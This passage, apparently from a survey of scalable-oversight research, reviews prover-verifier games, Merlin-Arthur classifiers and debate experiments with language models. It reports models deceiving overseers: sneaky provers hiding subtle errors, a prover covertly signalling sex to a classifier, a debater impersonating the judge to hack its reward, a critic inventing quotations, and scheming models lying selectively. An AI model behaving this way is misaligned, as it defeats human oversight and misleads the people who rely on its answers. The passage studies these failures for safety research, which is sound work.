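More worryingly, an equilibrium can be an invalid protocol. The paper's example doesn't quite show this, because its prover would gain by sending a different message on one question, but a simpler case does. Suppose there are two common lies, one rare lie, and one rare true claim that is easily mistaken for a lie. The verifier can mix four rules. Three are cautious: each accepts every true claim and catches a different lie. The fourth is a shortcut that catches both common lies but accepts the rare lie and rejects the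 rare true claim. Mixing the cautious rules equally would accept every true claim and catch each lie a third of the time, which makes a valid protocol. But if the two rare claims are rare enough, a verifier that minimises its average loss will rely almost entirely on the shortcut and get both of them wrong nearly every time.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the rewards on the worst question. In their game, *nip* (neural interactive proof), the verifier minimises $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$, the prover minimises $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s$, and the two can exchange several messages. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game. The approximation is loose enough that a protocol counts as valid even if it accepts some false claims 60% of the time and rejects some true ones 30% of the time. A user might therefore have to repeat it many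 times to get a reliable verdict.

To train the verifier on the question on which it does worst, the trainer has to find that question. One solution is to add a third player that searches for it, and the paper proves that this addition leaves the equilibria essentially unchanged. The third player must be able to produce any question, and the trainer must know the right answer to each question it produces.

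The paper also compares how much a verifier could check under different protocols if the provers had unlimited computing power:

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Claims the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | one | one, from the prover | NP |
| Debate | two, opposed | several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | one | several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | two on the same side, unable to communicate | several rounds | NEXP |

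In the first experiment, small networks had to tell whether two graphs of about ten vertices were isomorphic. With nip, the verifier learned to do this almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. The task suits nip because the verifier can pick a vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the game of Anil and colleagues.

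The second experiment used two language models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which judged whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the lone verifier, and mnip had the fewest.

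Part of this advantage came from the lone verifier's poor training. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training made the lone verifier much more accurate, but barely changed the average accuracy of the protocols. It did reduce the number of cases that each protocol always got wrong, though this count covers only the trained provers and the sampled programs. The experiments also left out some of the methods that the theory calls for, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against reading their work as a guarantee of safety.

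### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A different kind of guarantee concerns the evidence a prover shows. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train a classifier, Arthur, that sees only a small part of each input, such as a few pixels of an image. One prover, Merlin, picks a part to lead Arthur to the right class, and another, Morgana, picks one to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told who chose the part, and he may answer "don't know".

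Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a code. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands both show sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea when the picture contains a boat and the sky when it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes the two classes. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, which makes him answer "island".

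The guarantee is a lower bound on the *precision* of Merlin's features. Take a random picture, note the feature that Merlin shows, and draw another random picture that contains this feature. Precision is the probability that both pictures belong to the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ now be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class with Merlin's features, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each for the worse of the two classes. If the classes are equally common, then

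$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+k\,\epsilon_s},\qquad k=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

Anyone can measure the two error rates on test data. The number $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on pictures that contain one of his convincing features. Morgana therefore has to be about as good as Merlin at finding these features, but she doesn't have to play perfectly.

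The *asymmetric feature correlation*, $\kappa$, is a property of the data. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with two classes of seven pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures that each show one of those pieces of fruit, and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the two that show six objects. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so the precision is only 50%. Here $\kappa$ is 6, because the features that are spread over six pictures in one class are all in a single picture in the other.

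With both error rates at 5%, the bound is 90% if $k=1$ and 71% if $k=6$. From about $k=16$ on, it is below 50%, the precision of an uninformative feature. Nobody can currently check whether $\kappa$ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues can only bound it by the number of possible features in one input, which may be exponentially large. They assume $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate, and conjecture that even where $\kappa$ is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit this. In tests with pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this framework, whose original guarantees cover only two classes.

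Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. They trained the system on census data to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing Arthur a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled the sex through his choice of feature, showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required Arthur to withstand Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the sex openly. With a larger penalty, he stopped showing it, and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated.

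An auditor could use this to check a company's hiring system by bringing their own Morgana, but the check works only if this Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin. The researchers had also removed marital status and family relationship from the census data, because these correlate strongly with sex. With those columns included, Merlin could reveal a person's sex through an informative feature, and Morgana could not prevent this.

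## Does training against a sneaky prover make solutions easier to check?

The equilibrium theorem for written solutions assumes a prover that finds every convincing lie, and no training run can produce such a prover. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on a version of the game and asked whether people find a large model's solutions easier to check when it has learned to write solutions that a much smaller model can check. The theorem doesn't address this question. The researchers call ease of checking *legibility*. Solutions are legible to people if people accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones.

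### One model in two roles

The researchers used grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. They trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other. All the models were from the GPT-4 family and had some light training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

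Each round of training had two phases:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In the first round the solutions came from the untrained prover, and in later rounds some also came from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions were correct and half were wrong.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. The prompt assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.

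The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. It told the model not to point out the flaw and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. Successful lies went into the next verifier's training data, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones in every round.

For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Let $V'(z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$ minus the average score of the batch. A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is correct, and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. The reward was

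$$R(z)=\begin{cases} V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and } z \text{ fits the role,}\\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and } z \text{ doesn't fit the role,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'(z)\le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a batch of four solutions gets the scores 4, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 2. These are the rewards the batch would earn in each role:

| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
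|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B, correct | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, correct | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover loses less for B, a correct solution, than for C, an incorrect one that didn't convince the verifier. The theorem requires it to lose more for the correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized being convincing.

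The researchers also tried a reward closer to the one in the theorem. It gave a fixed penalty to solutions that didn't fit the prover's role and gave all others the verifier's score. With this reward, the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed didn't rise consistently from round to round. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could recognise which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could easily tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout this training. Under the reward in the table, it could do so by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did hardly better than guessing.

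### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model only to get the answer right. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two points in its training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper, and got no feedback on their answers. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

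The contractors could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions by the starting model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions by the model trained only for correctness. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

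The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in plots, but Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, which builds on the experiment, puts them at 60% and 80%. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the correctness-only model, so the starting model must have solved about 40%.

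| Model | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | well |
| Helpful prover, last round | about 60% | equally well |
| Correctness-only model | about 80% | with nearly twice as many errors |

The *legibility tax* is the 20 points of accuracy that a developer gives up for solutions people can check.

The researchers point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. That model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, so it must have passed through 60%, and its solutions may still have been readable then. The comparison of final models therefore doesn't show that the game was necessary. The trend across rounds is better evidence for the game, because the helpful prover's accuracy and legibility rose together.

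### Subtler errors

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. OpenAI gives two of its attempts at a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 times 5, or 15, and her father's as 75. Both multiplications in the round 3 attempt are correct, so a reader would have to compare the solution with the question to find the error.

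In another solution from round 3, the sneaky prover hid a division error behind a rounding step. The problem involves two flatmates who want to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover gave the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four whole gallons when three would have been enough.

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. The average rating rose over the training rounds, while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low, so the sneaky prover was learning to confine its errors to one place.

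People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions from round to round, though they still judged a fairly high share correctly. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Of the two, only fatigue could have produced a false decline, because practice would have improved their judgments in later rounds.

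The main study tested whether people can judge solutions from a model trained to be correct, including its unintentional mistakes, and found that they can. It contained no sneaky solutions. The only evidence on whether people can spot deliberate errors comes from a pilot with ten participants, whose accuracy on sneaky solutions tended to fall as the models were trained further. This isn't surprising, because the game trains the verifier on each new kind of deceptive solution, while human readers get no such training.

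### How large the verifier may be

Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute ($10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1.8}$). Outside this range, it failed in two ways.

With a verifier of relative size $10^{-4}$, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nonsense. On the problem about Shawna's father, one such prover repeatedly announced that it would introduce useful concepts, then answered 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

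Both cases might have succeeded with other training settings, since the mixture of training data was tuned for only one verifier size. If the limits are real, a developer can't keep the same verifier for long, because a prover with ten times as much compute would shrink the verifier's relative size from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. Nobody knows where a person with 45 seconds to check a solution would fall on this scale.

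### How hard the verifier was to fool

During training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. This could have been a side effect of sharing its weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. These attackers faced verifiers of several sizes, taken from five rounds. One group was trained with the reward in the table above, a second with the reward closer to the theorem, and a third with the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct.

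The attackers took longer to beat larger verifiers and those from later rounds. No attacker beat a verifier of relative size $10^{-2}$ from round 1 or later within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers of relative size $10^{-3}$ remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

The researchers also tested how well the verifier picks a correct solution from a large set. They gave it equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions by the helpful prover and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Large sets are a kind of attack because they are more likely to contain an unusually convincing mistake. Later verifiers picked a correct solution more often.

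These results fall far short of soundness as the theorem defines it, which requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution. With the two rewards that depend on correctness, an attack counted as a success only if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high *on average* as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that completely fooled the verifier on one problem in ten and failed on the rest would have counted as a failure. In addition, none of the attackers used the verifier's weights to search for weaknesses.

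The paper also defines soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, because a developer needs to trust only the models it asks for answers. This restriction is sensible, but it means the result doesn't carry over to a stronger successor model.

Even so, a verifier trained against a sneaky prover is probably much better than one that wasn't. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a verifier model without such training judged another model's answers. The other model learned to get its answers accepted by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

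*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single steps of a solution. A sneaky model changes a correct step into a wrong one, and a critic has to notice the error. To make sure the new step is wrong, a third model finishes the solution several times from both the original step and the changed one. The change is kept only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the changed one. After two rounds of training on these deliberate errors, the critic was also better at judging ordinary solutions. Its accuracy on a standard test set of steps that people had labelled as correct or wrong rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

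The opponents have to be well matched here too. The sneaky model from the first round won only 13.2% of its games against the critic from the same round, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers reached 77.7% accuracy only by pairing the sneaky model with an older, weaker critic.

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a sneaky model against an existing scoring model that did not learn. Of the sneaky model's solutions, 94.6% contained a giveaway, either an obvious mistake or a hint, which the scoring model tended to reward. When the sneaky model instead played against an opponent that was also learning, 92.6% of its solutions contained neither such a giveaway nor a correct derivation with a wrong answer tacked on. But that opponent was shown the right answer while it looked for the error, which a real overseer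 wouldn't be.

### Letting another model explain

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was larger than necessary because the same text served as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its working so that people can follow it. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026, using a game they call the *decoupled prover–verifier game*.

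They first train a *solver* for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites its solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. The researchers show it the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

Their theorem states that a verifier and a faithful translator belong to a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

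- *Faithfulness*: the translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- *Completeness*: whenever the translator's answer is correct, the verifier gives its text a score of 1.
- *Soundness*: the verifier gives every text with a wrong answer a score of 0.

The earlier theorem required the helpful prover to solve every problem. In this one, the solver may be wrong, and the translator must still keep its answer. When the solver is wrong, as Kim and Lee note, both translators are trying to trick the verifier, and only the verifier's soundness protects the user. In actual training, Kim and Lee reduced the faithful translator's incentive to do this by never giving it a positive reward for rewriting a wrong solution. The theorem also relies on the same unrealistic assumptions as the earlier one, including that the verifier can be perfect.

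For the experiment, Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, as solver and translator, and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Helpful prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

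The tax was almost 35 points in the ordinary game and 0.1 points in the decoupled one. This difference is little evidence of the translator's skill, however, because its prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. The ordinary prover also had to write its solution without working through the problem first, and Kim and Lee think this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

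Kim and Lee didn't test with people whether the translations were easier to check. They report that the texts generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that a shorter, more structured text isn't necessarily more legible. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. Before training, the faithful translator explained that 42 plus 126 is 168. After eight rounds, it calculated that today's number was 126 and then gave the answer as 168. The trained sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but gave the answer as 126. Both trained translators left out the addition that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, so the reader has to supply it.

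### Is the tax unavoidable?

Later work on reasoning models suggests that accuracy often improves without legibility, but that developers can sometimes get both. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for correctness alone on 40 kinds of task. They measured whether another model, reading only the reasoning with the answer removed, gave the same answer as when it could also see the question. This measure fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

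When the researchers added the measure to the reward, the reasoning became clearer and accuracy stayed about the same. Repeating the question in the reasoning is the obvious way to cheat, but the improvement remained after they removed such repetitions. But the training included no sneaky model, and the added reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, so a clear argument for a false answer earned it too. The method may therefore make honest reasoning easier to follow without making lies easier to catch.

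Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 existing open models and gave weaker models the first part of each to see whether they could finish the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful to the weaker ones (rank correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last in usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The 12 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes reasoning harder to use.

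### What a sneaky prover stands in for

A sneaky prover is meant to represent a model that deceives its overseers. In one respect it is a tougher opponent than a scheming model that wants a particular result, because it can argue for whichever wrong answer is easiest to defend. In the 2018 debates about handwritten digits, the liar also did better when it didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

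In other respects, the sneaky prover is a much easier opponent than a scheming model. It is prompted to give a wrong solution to every problem, whereas a scheming model could give correct and legible solutions for months and lie only when it has something to gain. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of lies and wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions. In training, where half the solutions are wrong, almost every rejection is justified. If a model lies once in 10,000 answers, the verifier rejects more than 500 correct solutions for every lie it catches, and its users may well stop paying attention to its rejections.

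Training needs problems with known answers, so the verifier learns only from lies that somebody could have detected without it. A scheming model would have most to gain from lying where the answer isn't known, for instance about whether a piece of code is safe to run. Kirchner and colleagues think training on more diverse problems could help there, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

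The people in the study were not much like overseers of a superior model either, since they could presumably have solved the problems themselves given more time. The 45-second limit made them weaker than the prover, but it can't put them in the position of someone who wouldn't understand the solution however long they looked at it.

The meaning of "sneaky" also depends on the game. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the design to models that search for evidence. Its sneaky searcher finds evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the model reading it wrongly declines to answer. This training makes the reader less likely to reject true claims but does not protect it against accepting false ones.

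As a side effect, the method also trains the helpful prover to fool the verifier, because Kirchner and colleagues used one model for both roles. A different prompt makes the model play the sneaky role, so anyone who deploys it deploys both provers. A developer could keep the roles in separate models, and the researchers suggest using the sneaky one to train critics.

Kirchner and colleagues also worry that any pressure on a model's reasoning may make *deceptive alignment* worse, by which they mean a model hiding its intentions. Their own method applies such pressure, because in their experiment the solution is also the text in which the model works out its answer. If that text revealed a plan to mislead the reader, a verifier would presumably give it a low score, and training would teach the model to leave the plan out of the text, though the model might still have it.

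The decoupled game avoids this pressure because the solver's reward depends only on its answer. Overseers could then read the solver's working for signs of bad intent, as long as they can still understand it after training for correctness alone. The translation can't replace that working, because training checks only that the translator keeps the solver's answer. The explanation people read may have nothing to do with how the solver reached the answer.

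## What happens when these protocols are run with language models?

Researchers can test a protocol by prompting existing models to play the roles or by training models under the protocol's rewards. Prompting takes little compute and shows how well a verifier handles arguments that models already produce. Training, which Kirchner and colleagues used to study legibility, shows what models learn to do when they are rewarded for winning. Soundness concerns the best possible dishonest prover, and training comes closer to producing one than prompting does.

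### Questioning a finished model

*Trust but Verify* tests *prover–verifier deliberation*, a protocol in which the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that looks weakest. If challenged, the prover must defend the claim or change its answer. If the verifier hasn't accepted after twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected. An answer passes only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed its answer along the way.

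The prover always defends the answer it believes is right, so these runs test how the verifier handles honest mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right and added two tests with a prover that lies. They drew on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

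| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |
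| GPQA Diamond, prover told to lie | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 198 (6%) | – |
| GPQA Diamond, prover told to lie strategically | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 198 (9%) | – |

Haiku's verdicts were informative on GPQA Diamond. Of the answers it accepted, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. *Trust but Verify* gives 84.2% and 52.2% for the same two models, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

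On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right. Of the answers it accepted, 15% were correct, compared with 22% of the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku challenging what it vaguely recognises and accepting what it can't evaluate at all.

The stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini as verifier, did better on the same questions. Of the answers that passed, 59% were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. But Gemini accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, a slightly higher share than Haiku accepted of Sonnet's. Gemini's verdicts were more informative only because it accepted far more of the right answers, so a verifier can be useful for sorting answers even when it is very far from sound.

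### Telling the prover to lie

For the last two rows of the table, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In the strategic version, they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku saw neither instruction. It accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of the runs with the simple instruction and 9.1% with the strategic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

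Haiku accepted lies less often than it accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes. But the mistakes came from 47 questions that were hard for Sonnet, while the lies covered all 198, including many that Haiku could presumably have answered by itself. The comparison may therefore understate the risk from a liar that can choose when to lie, since it would choose the hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues point out that these rates describe two particular strategies and don't limit what another prover could achieve. Sonnet had one attempt at each question and couldn't learn from its failures. A prover with its own copy of Haiku could test defences in advance and use only those that work. If Haiku reacted the same way every time, a prover that lied only on the 18 questions where the strategic defence succeeded would never be caught.

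A real bound would also require a different kind of verifier. Zhang and colleagues prove one for a person who checks a claim in small pieces, such as the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser picks one at random and compares the entries with fixed records. If there is a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with probability at least 1/100, whatever the prover says. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, a false claim survives each round with probability at most $1 - 0.9/100 = 0.991$. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the organiser needs

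$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.991} \;\approx\; 332$$

successful checks. So many checks also endanger true claims, because any slip could make the organiser reject a faultless schedule.

Haiku asks about whatever looks suspicious and may accept an answer without asking anything. Nobody can state a minimum probability that one of its questions will expose a lie, so the chance of missing a lie cannot be bounded by raising a per-question probability to the power $n$.

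### Does an opponent help the judge?

Early debate experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The debaters could read a short story, the judge saw only the passages they quoted, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that it also helped when language models debated. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and other colleagues, 2024) included tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and its results were more mixed.

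Forcing a debater to lie makes some comparisons hard to interpret. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, where one model argues for an answer without an opponent. If researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, debate may look good only because the baseline is bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this problem by not requiring any model to lie. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree.

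In three of the five tested pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right from wrong solutions by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic could classify solutions better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had objected, the judge checked much less and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, in which the judge examines the disputed step instead of taking a debater's word for it.

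Human judges may behave differently from model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference in debates where one side had to argue for a false statement. People and models may also share some weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories in which one debater accuses the culprit and the other has to accuse an innocent suspect.

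### Training debaters to win

The first training experiment to clearly improve a judge's accuracy used the same kind of reading task. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate against a copy of itself. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer, and the judge couldn't see the story. Each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer.

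Arnesen and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be a less gullible judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they did this because the judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. The retrained judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Both sides received the same training, so the honest side must have gained more from it than the dishonest side. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

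The strongest result so far comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used debate to train a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share $r$ of votes in her favour, and Bob's was $1-r$. The researchers didn't train the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

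Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. She added comments to her solutions and made them look as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, this behaviour didn't become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

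| How the model was rewarded | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| By the judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| By the judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| By comparison with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points. The stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

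Bob was never assigned a false position, but his reward often gave him a reason to argue for one. He earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, so once she was right three times out of four, in most debates he could win only by misleading the judge. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting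 Alice reply to the critique brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge.

In a separate test, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, to measure how well he could help the judge when he had a reason to be honest. He improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. The debate theorems assume that an honest debater who knows of a flaw can show it to the judge, but Bob had difficulty doing this.

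Kenton and colleagues also explicitly told the players to deceive. They prompted Alice to give a wrong final answer, and at first she complied, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. Bob, who was told to mislead the weakened judge, kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him.

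The difference makes sense given the rewards. Alice could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer, while Bob was rewarded for lies that worked. The result shows that training can override an instruction to lie when honesty earns more reward. We can infer little from it about a model that has learned to deceive rather than been told to, a case the researchers leave to future work.

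Whether Bob needs training at all is less clear. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having models write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting its most effective critiques gave no measurable further gain.

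Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that selecting among ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. Selection also can't teach Alice a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main experiments and says its results don't settle the question.

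### Prover–estimator debate with small models

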